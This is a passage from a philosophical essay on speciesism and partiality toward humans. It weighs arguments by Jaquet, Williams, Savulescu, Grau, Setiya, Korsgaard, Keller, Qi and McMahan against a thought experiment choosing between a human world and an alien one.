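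Modal personism would allow us to rank humans above rabbits, but it would give us no reason to rank humans above the beings of Strange if those beings are rational and self-aware.

### Jaquet's argument from biology

Jaquet accepts Kagan's criticism of Singer's argument but still thinks speciesism is wrong, and he offers a replacement:

1. We should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings that differ only in their merely biological properties.
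2. If so, a nonhuman's interests deserve the same consideration as a human's equal interests.
3. Therefore, a nonhuman's interests deserve the same consideration as a human's equal interests.

A merely biological property is one we have because we have a body, and it implies nothing about our minds. Examples are skin colour, hair colour and foot size. Jaquet thinks being human is another, since some humans have severe cognitive impairments and so membership in the species guarantees nothing about a person's mind. He borrows an example that Rachels took from a science fiction story by Eando Binder, in which a teacher from Mars suffers abuse from his pupils on Earth. The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and differs only in his body. The pupils are surely wrong to treat him worse for that.

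Kagan's example of the prisoners doesn't count against the argument, because guilt depends on what a man did and not on his body. Parenthood looks like a harder case, but the social relationship seems to be what matters there, since a couple with one biological child and one adopted child would do wrong to favour the biological child on that ground. Jaquet treats age similarly. If surgeons could put the mind of a twenty-year-old into the body of a ten-year-old, we ought to let the resulting person vote.

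Jaquet argues that his first premise does not beg the question, because some speciesists accept it. These speciesists argue instead that being human is a social property, like belonging to a community. Jaquet replies that some humans live in complete isolation and are still human.

Other speciesists reject the premise. *Slandering Speciesism* calls it a "dogmatic a priori intuition" that theorists repeat without argument. That is unfair to Jaquet, who argues that if skin colour, sex and foot size make no difference to how much someone counts, it would be surprising if species did. Jaquet's argument also doesn't beg the question just because opponents reject one of its premises.

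The evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly all the examples are differences among humans. A speciesist can agree that none of these differences matters and still think species is an exception. The teacher from Mars is better evidence because he isn't human, and anyone who makes that exception should explain why it doesn't apply to him.

*Slandering Speciesism* argues that a person needs some idea of who "we" are to reason about what "we" should do, and that species is the most important category for understanding what each of us is. Species explains our minds, sexuality and social feelings better than race or tribe does. On this view, we are bound to other humans because they are the same kind of thing as ourselves, not because they all have some wonderful quality. But the beings of Strange could be bound to each other in the same way, and the paper even accepts that extraterrestrials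 who could make agreements with us would have claims on us just as humans do. The tie between members of a species may give a woman a reason to favour her own kind, but it gives her no reason to think that others matter less.

Jaquet's argument also has a gap between its premises. The first premise covers only beings that differ in *nothing but* their merely biological properties. Jaquet relies on this restriction when he discusses a young man and an old man who both need a heart transplant, saying that the principle doesn't apply to people who differ psychologically. But an ordinary adult human and a pig also differ psychologically, so the principle shouldn't apply to them either. Jaquet tries to bridge the gap by observing that being human is the only property that all humans have and all nonhumans lack. This supports the more modest conclusion that "he's only a pig" is a bad reason for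 discounting a pig's interests, but it doesn't show that nothing about the pig's mind could be a good reason.

The Martian teacher has the same cares and interests as a human, while the beings of Strange have minds that no human can imagine. Someone who discounted their welfare because they aren't *Homo sapiens* would make the pupils' mistake, but Jaquet's principle would not apply if she discounted it because of what their minds are like.

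### Who is a speciesist, and what the word should mean

In his 2025 paper, Jaquet defends the common view that most people are speciesists against three attempts to deny it. One is Kagan's, which relies on people's respect for Superman, who isn't human. Jaquet replies that a white woman who treats black people worse than white people is obviously a racist, even if she has nothing against Asians or Latinos. Similarly, people who respect Superman could still be speciesists about pigs. He also doubts that people would treat aliens as equals, since Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that over half of their participants would save a human rather than an alien with similar mental abilities. This finding doesn't settle the matter, because a participant could save the human out of loyalty and still believe that the alien has the same moral status.

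Travis Timmerman argues that self-described speciesists would abandon their view if they thought about certain strange cases. One is a baby with human parents and an ordinary human appearance, whose mutated DNA makes her a different species by genetic standards. Another is a human whom a scientist has altered to look exactly like a dog. On any definition of the species, one of them isn't human, yet nobody would want to say that this one matters less. Jaquet expects people to insist that both are human and that the biologists' definitions are wrong.

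Jaquet also considers the possibility, drawn from the work of Stijn Bruers, that people use species only as a rough sign of rationality and self-awareness. Bruers himself doesn't conclude that people aren't speciesists. To test the idea, Jaquet imagines glasses that make rational, self-aware beings appear to shine. If people cared only about those traits, they would buy the glasses and begin treating humans who don't shine the way they now treat animals. That seems hard to believe. Jaquet thinks people mention intelligence because it sounds like a better justification than "they're human".

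Whether people are speciesists also depends on what the word means. Horta includes wrongness in the definition of speciesism. Jaquet objects with the example of a man who helps bald aliens because they are miserable. Under a similar definition of racism, the man would be a racist if misery turned out not to be a good reason for giving someone's interests extra weight. But he doesn't seem to be a racist, even if he is wrong about misery. Jaquet prefers to define speciesism by its cause, as worse treatment or consideration that species membership explains, whatever reasons people give for it.

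Fjellstrom also keeps condemnation in the definition. On his account, an opinion that favours normal members of one's own species is speciesist only if nobody in one's intellectual surroundings has an impartial and reasonably plausible justification for it. He can therefore call a well-defended preference for humans "non-speciesist humanism". But his definition has the odd result that a professor's opinion could stop being speciesist when a colleague thought of such a justification. Jaquet's definition avoids this, because a new argument doesn't change what caused the professor to favour humans.

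### Whose interests count, and what is good for them

In the example of Hugh and Pete, Jaquet stipulates that Chopin does as much good for Hugh, a human, as mud does for Pete, a pig. Singer's principle applies once we know that two interests are equal, but it doesn't tell us how to find out whether they are. A person might give the pig's interests the same weight as a human's and still think that an hour of Chopin is worth more than an hour in the mud.

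This is why the charge of speciesism mostly doesn't apply to the music teacher, who would be just as happy with a nonhuman choir. He can accept all of Singer's premises and still believe that a universe without music has lost something very good.

Singer and Rachels also give special value to human lives, because humans have biographies and care about their own futures. Singer calls preferences about one's own future "the most central and significant preferences a being can have". Neither regards this view as speciesism. Raymond Frey, a philosopher who also ranks normal human lives higher, asked himself whether he was using human-centred criteria to assess every kind of life. Fjellstrom finds neither Frey nor Singer convincing on this point, and notes that Rachels ends up calling a biographical life more valuable "to us".

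The same difficulty arises for Garden and Strange. If Singer is right, nobody may give human welfare a weight *w* above 1 on the ground that the beings of Strange matter less. Someone who simply adds up welfare would then have to prefer Strange at 60 to Garden at 50. But outside an invented example, she would have to estimate the value of a life in Strange herself, by comparing experiences no human has had with experiences like listening to Chopin. If she estimated it at 40, she would choose Garden, even while giving every unit of welfare in both worlds the same weight.

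## Bernard Williams's defence of the human point of view, and his critics

To estimate what a life in Strange is worth, someone has to judge it from some point of view. Critics of speciesism hope for one that belongs to no particular species. Williams thought that no such point of view exists, and that people who try to reach it may end up agreeing to their own removal. He argued this in *The Human Prejudice*, which the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu attacked at length in 2010, while calling it the most sophisticated defence of its kind. Singer had published a shorter reply in 2009. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against both, although he opposes factory farming and finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling.

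### No cosmic point of view

Renaissance writers disagreed about whether human beings were splendid, as Petrarch's followers thought, or hideously fallen, as Luther did, but nearly all of them assumed that humanity's fate mattered to the universe, or at least to God. Williams thinks this assumption survives in people who believe they have given it up. Bertrand Russell, for example, wrote mournfully about how tiny and short-lived humanity is in the vastness of space, as though this made us unimportant to the universe. Williams replies that if there is no cosmic point of view, human beings are neither important nor unimportant from it.

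That leaves the human point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal. Williams calls it a mistake to suppose, as critics often do, that anyone who puts humans first must secretly believe that humans are more important in absolute terms. When a fire brigade sends everything it has because there are people inside a burning building, the firefighters need only think that people are more important *to us*. Describing *The Human Prejudice* when it was a lecture, Williams said that it is the critics who project human attitudes onto the universe.

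### "It's a human being"

A critic can grant all this and still ask why "she's human" should be a good reason for saving someone's life when "he's white" is a bad reason for giving someone a job.

Williams replies that racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a reason. For a long time they discriminated, and since everyone they talked to did the same, nobody asked them why. When people started asking, racists made claims about intelligence or moral character. These claims at least looked relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false, and racists believed them because they helped keep the system going.

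People who favour humans behave differently. They say so openly, for instance by talking about human rights, and they don't usually give a further reason. It is also hard to see what reason they could give. Humans have literature and advanced technology, but these seem irrelevant to whether we may eat pigs. To justify insecticide in this way, a farmer would have to say that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects. Williams thinks the spread and variety of insects are as spectacular as anything in evolution, so even if one kind of animal deserved to flourish more than the rest, it isn't clear why it should be us.

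He admits that this difference in structure doesn't prove the preference is innocent. A critic could say that a prejudice nobody bothers to justify is especially deep, and that humans get away with it because only a few other humans ask them to justify it.

Savulescu objects that the difference is an accident of history. Racists could have treated skin colour as a final reason, and people who favour humans could have invented excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu is right on the point that matters for the dispute. If everyone in a town openly preferred white people and saw no need to explain why, their attitude would have the structure that Williams finds in our preference for humans,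 and it would be no better for that. The contrast means that a critic can't condemn the preference for humans merely because it resembles racism, but it doesn't show that "she's human" is a good reason.

Williams draws a better contrast between speciesism and racism. The only question for us about other animals is how we should treat them, because they have no views about how everyone should live together. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, because he ignores their views on how everyone should live together. This difference is real as things are now, and Grau notes that Savulescu passes over it. But it would not help anyone to defend Garden, because the beings of Strange might have such views too.

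### Why personhood does no better

Singer proposes that an individual's moral importance depends on whether it has the traits that make someone a person, such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense, rather than on whether it is human. Williams asks why these traits are morally relevant if being human isn't.

One possible reason to favour the traits of personhood is that we value them, but we also value human beings, so this gives personhood no advantage over being human. Another is that a universe with rational beings in it is better. Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic point of view, along with the agreeable idea that the traits most of us happen to have are "cheered on by the universe".

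Williams's position does not commit him to protecting everything that is biologically human. An embryo belongs to the species, but he doesn't think it is yet a human being. He borrows a remark from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who told an opponent of abortion that a man promised a chicken dinner would have a complaint if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

Savulescu replies that we value the traits of persons because we have reason to. Similarly, the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we care, and a person can believe this without believing that the universe has a point of view. Savulescu and Williams disagree about what reasons are. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if he could reach the decision to do it by sound deliberation from motivations he already has. Savulescu objects that, on this theory, parents who didn't care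 about their children would have no reason to care about them.

Grau answers that Savulescu oversimplifies the theory. Williams counts loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among a person's motivations, and thinks reflection and imagination can change them. An indifferent father may therefore have a reason to love his son, if he could come to love him by thinking properly about what he already cares about. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't cover a father who would remain indifferent however well he deliberated. Williams has to say that this father has no reason to love his son, and Savulescu will still find that incredible.

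Grau's other reply is better. Even if some reasons don't depend on our motivations, a reason to care about human beings could be one of them. Savulescu would need a separate argument that rationality gives us such a reason and humanity doesn't. Instead he appeals to what people do. Doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, and he takes this to show that what we really value is personhood. Grau responds with the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse is neither rational nor sentient, but it was a human being, and people would be appalled at the idea of eating it. Our practices suggest that we value both personhood and humanity, though McMahan would add that a practice can be mistaken.

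Williams has a good reply to anyone who thinks that rationality or language obviously matters more than humanity, but a weaker one to someone who appeals to pain. If a deer is burning to death in a forest, its pain seems to be a good reason to put the fire out, and citing that pain does not sound like boasting about ourselves, as praising our own rationality might. Savulescu is right that this reason holds without a cosmic spectator. Williams infers too quickly that, because nobody is watching from the cosmos, nothing is good or bad except from someone's point of view.

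Savulescu also says, at least six times by Grau's count, that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of which animals can interbreed or how their chromosomes are arranged. To show how little we care about such facts, he imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made from silicon rather than carbon, which most of us would probably get used to.

Grau agrees that we would, but he thinks this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species has no moral importance, because our silicon neighbours would still be human in the everyday sense. The everyday concept is much older than genetics, and the philosopher Raimond Gaita says people built it out of their responses to each other. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams, and Grau reads it as making a similar point.

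This reply deals with Savulescu's example and weakens Jaquet's argument from biology, which assumes that being human is like having large feet. But if our silicon neighbours are human because they joke, grieve and raise children as we do, those likenesses seem to be what matters. Anyone who gives this reply must then explain why a man who could never do any of these things is human in the same sense. Williams would presumably say that we already treat him as one of us. That is true of most of us, but it won't persuade anyone who is asking whether we should.

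### The ideal observer

Williams turns next to suffering, which matters more to Singer's own case than the traits of persons do. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows everything and favours nobody. Our sympathy fades with distance, so we care more about a child next door than one overseas, and more about a human than a hen. We are supposed to correct this bias by asking what the observer, whose sympathy doesn't fade, would want.

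Williams asks us to imagine being this observer for a few seconds, feeling every pain that any creature feels at that moment as vividly as if it were our own or our child's. He thinks this would be unbearable, and that someone who had even glimpsed it and acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that the model has things backwards. In his view, compassion for animals is a human feeling, which we can extend from where we are, and we can stay sane only because we are unable to care equally about all suffering.

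Savulescu and Singer both call this a straw man. It seems to assume an observer who wants only to minimise suffering, whereas Singer has always counted happiness too. If each life in Garden contains 80 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, which gives the stipulated welfare of 50, then its 10 billion people have 800 billion units of happiness and 300 billion of suffering in total. An observer who noticed only the suffering would want to destroy Garden, but one who also noticed the happiness would want to keep it. Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would think the actual world is worse than nothing.

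Grau thinks the objection covers every version of the model, because anyone who resembled us and took on all that pain would be too tormented for pleasure to console him. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if this required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau suspects that Williams had a similar thought about the observer.

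This isn't a convincing reply. Alyosha may refuse because it is wrong to use a child in that way, not because he has judged that the pain outweighs everyone's happiness. In any case, utilitarians need the observer's judgement, not his feelings. A doctor who felt every patient's pain would be no use in a field hospital, but it doesn't follow that she is mistaken about who needs the morphine. Savulescu remarks that Singer manages to care about all suffering and still exist. Grau rightly says that Singer comes nowhere near feeling it all, but utilitarianism doesn't require him to.

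A different objection to the observer works better. In a footnote, Grau mentions Williams's earlier doubt about whether a dispassionate observer would favour utilitarianism. If the observer has no feelings, we have to tell him what to care about before he can advise us. A critic of speciesism will tell him to count all welfare equally, and someone who favours humans will tell him to count human welfare for more. His advice then can't be independent evidence that either of them is right.

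### Visitors who mean well

Williams ends by imagining creatures from another planet who can argue with us. They must be intelligent to have travelled here, and they live by rules that they understand. If they had come to eat us, he argues, it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to, and we would defend ourselves. He is more interested in visitors who mean well but are still hard to live with.

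Williams imagines one group of aliens who are kind and want to live closely with us, but who are unforgettably disgusting. What seem to be their faces seethe with what look like worms. A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally important and their ugliness isn't. But Williams asks us to suppose that they also want, without any aggression, to make the world more disgusting by our standards.

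The visitors in his other case are moderately good-looking, reasonable and benevolent. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much species self-assertion or cultural independence leads to trouble. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

Williams expects human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would campaign under a slogan like "Defend humanity". He compares them to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to their own people. That appeal is plainly an ethical one, though others may reject it, and so is an appeal to loyalty to one's species. He thinks we already have the concept of species loyalty, because it moves us when we give someone special consideration for being human. We have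 never had to spell it out because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in return.

The collaborators have to rely on principles they share with the aliens. Suppose those principles require us to give up our prejudices because prejudice causes injustice. If the aliens then found that our prejudices were incurable, the same principles might require us to accept our own removal. A collaborator who hesitated couldn't rule out that her reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left for her is "Which side are you on?"

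Savulescu answers that we could resist out of self-interest, as a soldier might desert when duty requires him to die for his country. Grau rightly says this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether the collaborators' morality would let us resist. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would see no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he says, we should reject the instinct to side with our species, just as we should reject the instinct to side with our tribe. Diamond, who defends Williams in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), thinks Singer misunderstood the essay, and she connects it with Williams's criticisms of moral theory in general. Singer does seem to attribute to Williams a rule, "my species, right or wrong", that Williams never laid down. Williams says only that species loyalty is a coherent ethical idea that people may argue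 over, as they argue over loyalty to a nation. Williams is therefore not defending tribalism, but Singer still has no reason to change his answer.

A person can reject both Singer's answer and loyalty to the species. Someone who rejects speciesism could still resist the aliens because she thinks it wrong to kill innocent people, whatever their species. She could also object if the aliens wanted to alter our minds without our consent. Williams's argument is a serious problem for people who judge everything by its consequences, but there are other ways to be impartial.

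Loyalty to the species also doesn't explain everything that troubles us about these visitors. We would mind just as much if a human political movement wanted to fill the world with worms. We would be defending the look and feel of familiar surroundings, which is closer to what the music teacher wants than to what the great-grandmother does.

Williams grants that group loyalty often comes with violence and with lies about other groups. He also says that many people dislike such loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't explore why, and this difference in attitude raises a difficulty for his own example. The aliens are stronger than we are, so when we imagine resisting them we feel the sympathy that people feel for a threatened minority. But we are by far the dominant group among Earth's animals. A person could admire the resisters and still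 be suspicious of the same slogan outside a slaughterhouse. Williams partly agrees, saying that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals. He thinks that they are wrong about the framework, and that concern for animals is itself part of being humane.

Williams's view supports the ninety-year-old who votes for Garden, at least to the extent that it implies she has overlooked nothing. If we told her that Strange at 60 was simply the better world, he would ask from whose point of view. The music teacher can also say that singing is important to him without having to prove that it is important from a cosmic point of view. But Williams gives no way of deciding how much more important something is to us, such as whether loyalty is worth 100 billion units of welfare or 4,500 billion. A person could share all his doubts about the cosmic point of view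 and still feel that, somewhere between those figures, the welfare at stake outweighed her loyalty. A being from Strange could use the same reasoning to vote for Strange. Williams suggests that if both worlds existed, the best we could manage might be a non-aggression pact.

Savulescu, by contrast, says that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. Grau doubts that argument will ever fully settle such a disagreement. He thinks that philosophers such as Singer and Savulescu trust moral theory to overrule our ordinary attitudes, while Williams and Diamond do not, and that this difference in sensibility underlies their other disagreements.

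### Setiya and the nature of the reasoner

In *Humanism* (2019), the philosopher Kieran Setiya also defends putting humans first. He argues that we have a reason to care about other humans that doesn't extend to animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. He wants to respect the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, and his view covers them. It therefore avoids a problem with modal personism, which ranked Jane below Grace because Jane's disability was genetic.

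Setiya thinks that we can keep this special concern only if we accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Broadly, such accounts say that what counts as reasoning well about how to act depends on the kind of creature doing the reasoning. An owl with good eyesight can see in the dark, but a human who can't has nothing wrong with her eyes. Similarly, if special concern for other humans is part of reasoning well as a human being, then a person who lacks it reasons less well, and we don't need to derive that concern from a more general principle.

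On Williams's theory of reasons, a person who felt no loyalty to humanity, and could not come to feel it through sound deliberation, would have no reason to be loyal. An account like this would add what his theory lacks, since an Aristotelian can say that she has the reason anyway, just as a parent who feels nothing for his child still has reason to look after the child.

It is hard to say which parts of human nature set the standard. Humans seem to take to tribal hostility about as easily as to friendship, and nobody wants to conclude that a person who lacks that hostility is reasoning badly. An Aristotelian will say that hostility is a defect and friendship isn't, which is surely correct. But the Aristotelian needs to show this without already assuming which attitudes are good, because a critic of speciesism will call special concern for humans a defect too.

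If reasons depend on the nature of the reasoner, the intelligent Martian may have no reason to put humans first. She and a being from Strange would each reason well by the standards of their own kind. So an Aristotelian who prefers Garden needn't claim that the beings of Strange matter less.

Setiya compares humans with other animals, though, and putting humans before beings who can reason and keep promises is a further step. His conclusion also applies more directly to choosing whether to save Garden or Strange than to choosing which to create. A reason to care about human beings is a reason to rescue them from danger, but it isn't obviously a reason to create ten billion of them, unless reasoning well as a human being also includes wanting humanity to continue.

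### Korsgaard and tethered value

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, agrees with Williams that there is no cosmic scale of importance, but she draws a conclusion from this that he does not. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), a summary of her 2018 book about animals, she says that value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone and whatever is important must be important *to* someone. A review also titled *Fellow Creatures* gives the examples of coffee, which matters because it matters to humans, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels.

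It follows that humans can't simply be more important than other animals. As Sebo (2019) explains in his review, they would have to be more important to *everyone*, including the other animals. Human civilisation isn't important to a rabbit running from a fox. This is why Korsgaard says, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, that it makes "almost no sense" to call humans more important.

Korsgaard rejects the argument that human lives are better because humans can enjoy art and understand science. She thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. A pig is no worse off for missing Chopin, because the music would not benefit it. She also denies that humans are superior because they can act morally, since animals are not subject to moral standards and so haven't failed to meet them.

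Korsgaard's further argument, in *On the Value of People and Animals*, starts from Kant's distinction between price and dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a being with dignity has no equivalent. Korsgaard thinks that utilitarians treat people and animals as containers for pleasure, interchangeable if they hold the same amount. She objects that this ignores whom the pleasure is good for. If I give up a small pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow, I get something in return. But if someone takes my pleasure away to give you a larger one, nobody gets anything in return, because I have only lost and you gave nothing up.

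Kant thought that only moral beings have dignity. Korsgaard extends it to every creature for whom things can be good or bad. She argues that when we pursue our own good, we treat it as something others should respect too, and that our claim to this respect rests only on being creatures for whom life can go well or badly. Animals are also such creatures, so we have to treat their good in the same way. The New York Review of Books, in its review of her book, contrasts this with utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from the idea that happiness is good absolutely, whereas Korsgaard needs a long ethical argument to reach that conclusion about every conscious creature's happiness. Because dignity isn't a matter of degree, no creature can have more of it than another.

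Korsgaard and Williams disagree less than one might expect. She rejects the claim that animals matter less than humans, but Williams never made that claim. He said only that humans are more important to us. They differ over what the critics of speciesism have got wrong. Williams thinks that when these critics ask us to look beyond our loyalties, they are asking us to judge from no point of view at all. Korsgaard thinks that the way we value ourselves already commits us to valuing animals.

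Korsgaard's case against ranking creatures is a good one, but her objection to adding up the goods of different creatures is harder to accept. A dog's pain may be bad only for the dog, yet a vet with two patients can see that a crushed leg is worse for one than a thorn is for the other. Korsgaard can allow that comparison without adding anything up. It is less clear what she can say about a lifeboat that could reach either one swimmer or five. She would point out that nobody compensates the swimmer who drowns, but most of us still think the boat should go to the five.

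If goods cannot be added across individuals, the figures for Garden and Strange matter much less, because no individual enjoys the 500 billion units in Garden or the 600 billion in Strange at 60. Korsgaard would therefore refuse to destroy Garden to make room for Strange, even at 500, because the humans would lose everything and get nothing in return. She objects in the same way to plans to replace wild predators with gentler animals, which she compares to gentrification, since the old residents have to leave and don't benefit from the nicer ones moving in. By the same reasoning, humans may not destroy Strange to make room for Garden.

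Korsgaard's view supports the music teacher less than Williams's does. The teacher would regret a universe without singing, but if its inhabitants had no use for singing, their lives would not be worse without it. Its absence would be a loss to no one there, so on Korsgaard's view it is hard to see how it could be a loss.

Korsgaard's view is least helpful when neither world exists yet. Nobody is waiting to be born who would be better off in Strange than in Garden, so tethered value gives no reason to pick Strange, however high its welfare. It gives no reason to pick Garden either, since she doesn't think that we have reason to preserve a species as such. But suppose the choice were between creating Strange at a welfare of 500 and creating an entirely different population whose lives were barely worth living, at a welfare of 1. Nobody in either population would exist in the other, so neither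 choice would make anyone better off, yet it would be very odd to be indifferent between them.

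## Whether belonging to one species is a relationship that justifies partiality

Williams thought loyalty to one's species could be an honest ethical motive, but he didn't say how strong a reason it gives or what it allows people to do. Those who accept partiality usually have family and friends in mind. We can therefore ask what justifies favouring a friend, and whether it also holds between two humans who have never met.

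### Why a friend may come first

Suppose a woman's friend and a stranger both urgently need a lift to hospital, and she has room in her car for only one of them. Almost everyone thinks she may take her friend, but philosophers disagree about why. In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) distinguishes three explanations.

On the projects view, the reason comes from the friend's place in the woman's life and commitments. Williams, the usual source for this view, thought that a person's deepest commitments give her a reason to go on living at all, so a morality that required her to set them aside would ask too much. A human stranger has no such place in the woman's life. She could make the survival of humanity her project, as some people do, and then she would have a reason to prefer Garden. But someone else could make bringing about Strange his project, and on this view his reason would be as good as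 hers.

Projects are also optional in a way that relationships aren't. Samuel Scheffler points out that it isn't wrong for a man to give up the violin, but it is wrong for him to ignore his daughter's needs. Lange similarly distinguishes being allowed to do less than the impartial best from having a duty to put certain people first. If preferring Garden is a project, people may pursue it, but voting for Strange doesn't violate a duty to humanity.

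Scheffler and Niko Kolodny are the best-known defenders of the relationships view, on which the friendship itself gives the woman her reason. For Scheffler, part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing it as a reason to look after the friend. Kolodny puts more weight on history, since two people are friends because of what they have done together and how they have cared for each other. Strangers have no such history, but Scheffler allows that members of a recognised group can have a relationship without ever having met. Humanity might be such a group, but so might a race. To accept partiality based on species but not on race, we would need to show that people have good reason to value being fellow humans and no good reason to value being fellow whites.

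Keller defends the individuals view, on which the friend gives the reason for partiality. A mother who visited her son in hospital and said that she was doing it for the sake of their relationship would sound rather cold, because she ought to be there for *him*. Łukomska, who prefers the projects view, summarises Keller's view in *Prawo do stronniczości. Gdyby Williams mógł odpowiedzieć Kellerowi* (2017). On his view, partiality responds to the unique worth of a particular person, and the relationship determines what the response should be. But a human stranger and a being from Strange both have unique worth. If a woman should respond to them differently, it must be because she is related to them differently, and whether sharing a species justifies a different response is the question we began with.

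Löschke (2014), in *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, argues that Keller's account misrepresents agent-relative reasons, and it is puzzling how the son's worth, which anybody can recognise, gives his mother a reason that the other visitors lack. *Justifying Partiality* combines the accounts, arguing that individuals and relationships both contribute to the weight of our reasons. That may well be right about friendship, but the species tie still needs its own defence, because the mere existence of two humans doesn't provide a project, a history or a worth that others lack.

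Lange also discusses two general objections to duties of partiality. The voluntarist objection is that people shouldn't have special duties they never agreed to take on. This would rule out special duties to other humans, since nobody agrees to be born human, but it would also rule out duties between sisters for the same reason. The distributive objection is that special duties give more to people inside a group at the expense of those outside, who may already be worse off. This is a more serious problem for partiality towards humans on Earth, where we already take most of what there is, than it is when Garden and Strange both start at 50.

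### One very large family

Perhaps strangers don't need a history together, because they are relatives. All living humans share more recent ancestors with each other than with any living animal. If blood ties give family members reasons to help each other, then a weaker version of the same reason might extend to all of humanity. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* states the argument carefully before rejecting it. In simplified form, it goes:

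1. Even the most distant relationship by ancestry between two living humans gives each a substantial reason to promote the other's interests.
2. The closest relationship by ancestry between a human and any living animal gives no such reason, or a much weaker one.
3. Therefore, ancestry gives every human a substantial reason to promote any other human's interests, and at most a much weaker reason to promote an animal's.

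The argument is attractive because it starts from family duties, which hardly anybody denies. It also avoids the argument from marginal cases, because a person who can't reason is as much our relative as anybody else.

The objection compares two cases. In the first, a seventh cousin you have never heard of knocks on your door. He is in financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a large loan from you would probably rescue him. In the second, the visitor is a man whom scientists made from nonliving material. He has no ancestors, so you are more closely related to a mushroom than to him. The scientists created him as an infant, somebody sent him for adoption by mistake, and he grew up without knowing where he came from. He has the same troubles as the cousin, and as many people care about him.

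It seems obvious that you have no stronger reason to lend money to the cousin than to the other visitor. If that's right, being seventh cousins gives people at most a negligible reason to help each other, since the two visitors are otherwise the same.

We then need only assume that ancestry never matters *more* as relatives become more distant. We can measure distance by counting the generations from one relative up to their most recent common ancestor and down to the other, which gives 2 for siblings, 4 for first cousins and 16 for seventh cousins. By one estimate, the most distantly related people alive are fiftieth cousins, a distance of 102. If the reason is negligible at 16, it is also negligible at 102, and premise 1 is false.

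A defender might point out that many people would think they owed more to a long-lost brother than to the artificial man, even if they had never met either. The paper explains this by the benefits of a social norm. People gain a great deal from having a few others who care about them very much, and helping a brother supports that arrangement. They gain very little from an enormous network of people who each favour them slightly. The paper admits that this explanation is partly a guess about psychology. But the objection doesn't depend on it, because even if close ancestry matters a great deal, the reason it gives for partiality could fade to almost nothing by the seventh cousin.

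I find it hard to fault the comparison, but it defeats only the appeal to ancestry. By most biological standards the artificial man is human, and anyone who values humanity for itself can say that this is why he deserves the loan as much as the cousin does.

Even if shared ancestry justified partiality, it would not always support preferring Garden. If the beings of Strange were our altered descendants, and scientists had assembled Garden's first humans from nonliving material, shared ancestry would be a reason to prefer Strange.

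### Qi's mitigated speciesism

Qi (2016), in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, thinks that species does ground special obligations, but only limited ones. He calls this mitigated speciesism, and he gets the limits from thinking about families. There are three:

- **Comparable interests.** If two children want the same piece of cake, a father may give it to his own. If the other child is starving and his own is well fed, he should give it to the starving child.
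- **Private resources.** A mother may spend her own money on her son, but she may not give him a public job that somebody else deserves.
- **Positive obligations.** If two children are drowning, a father may rescue his own. If two children are starving, he may not rob the other child of her food to feed his own.

Qi applies the same limits to species. If a human and a dog are both starving, we may give our own food to the human. But we should get wet to save a drowning cat. Qi also holds that we may not destroy every wild habitat for human benefit, because habitats are public resources that belong to all species.

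These limits are sensible, but they don't show that the special obligation they limit exists. Qi bases the obligation on what he calls a thick concept of species membership, which includes rationality, self-consciousness, common values and social bonds, whether actual or potential. The beings of Strange might have most of these. Some humans have few of them, and Qi wants to protect those humans too. He says that their interests take priority over an animal's comparable interests because they can suffer, but the animal can suffer as well.

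He also considers the objection that his reasoning would justify "mitigated racism". He replies that this might not be so bad within the three limits. A woman who can save only one of two drowning children might choose the girl because she is a girl, and Qi doesn't think we would blame her much. This example is too mild. A rich man might give his own money to strangers in need, but only if they are white. He would respect all three limits whenever the strangers' needs were comparable, and most people would still think something was badly wrong with him. Either the limits are incomplete or race is not the kind of tie that can justify partiality, and if race is not, Qi has to explain why species is.

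Mitigated speciesism also gives less support to Garden than one might expect. The ninety-year-old's deciding vote on which world will exist is surely a public decision, not a private choice about how to spend her own money. Under Qi's limits, she should therefore set aside her loyalty to humans when she votes.

### McMahan's two objections

McMahan was already a longtime vegetarian when he wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams, who was always disparaging about vegetarians. McMahan was too intimidated to argue and assumed that Williams must have had good reasons. In *Bernard Williams*, McMahan recalls his disappointment when he finally read *The Human Prejudice* after Williams's death. He makes two objections to it, both granting for the sake of argument that being fellow humans is a significant relation.

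McMahan distinguishes benefiting from harming. A father has a much stronger reason to help his child, or protect her from harm, than to do the same for a stranger. But it would be absurd to think that his reason not to kill the stranger is much weaker because the stranger isn't his child. McMahan applies this to a human being whose mental capacities and potential are like an animal's. Sharing a species may give us a stronger reason to help this person than to help the animal. But if we learned that he belonged to another species, our reason not to torment or kill him would hardly be weaker. Partiality therefore can't justify slaughterhouses, because they harm animals rather than fail to help them.

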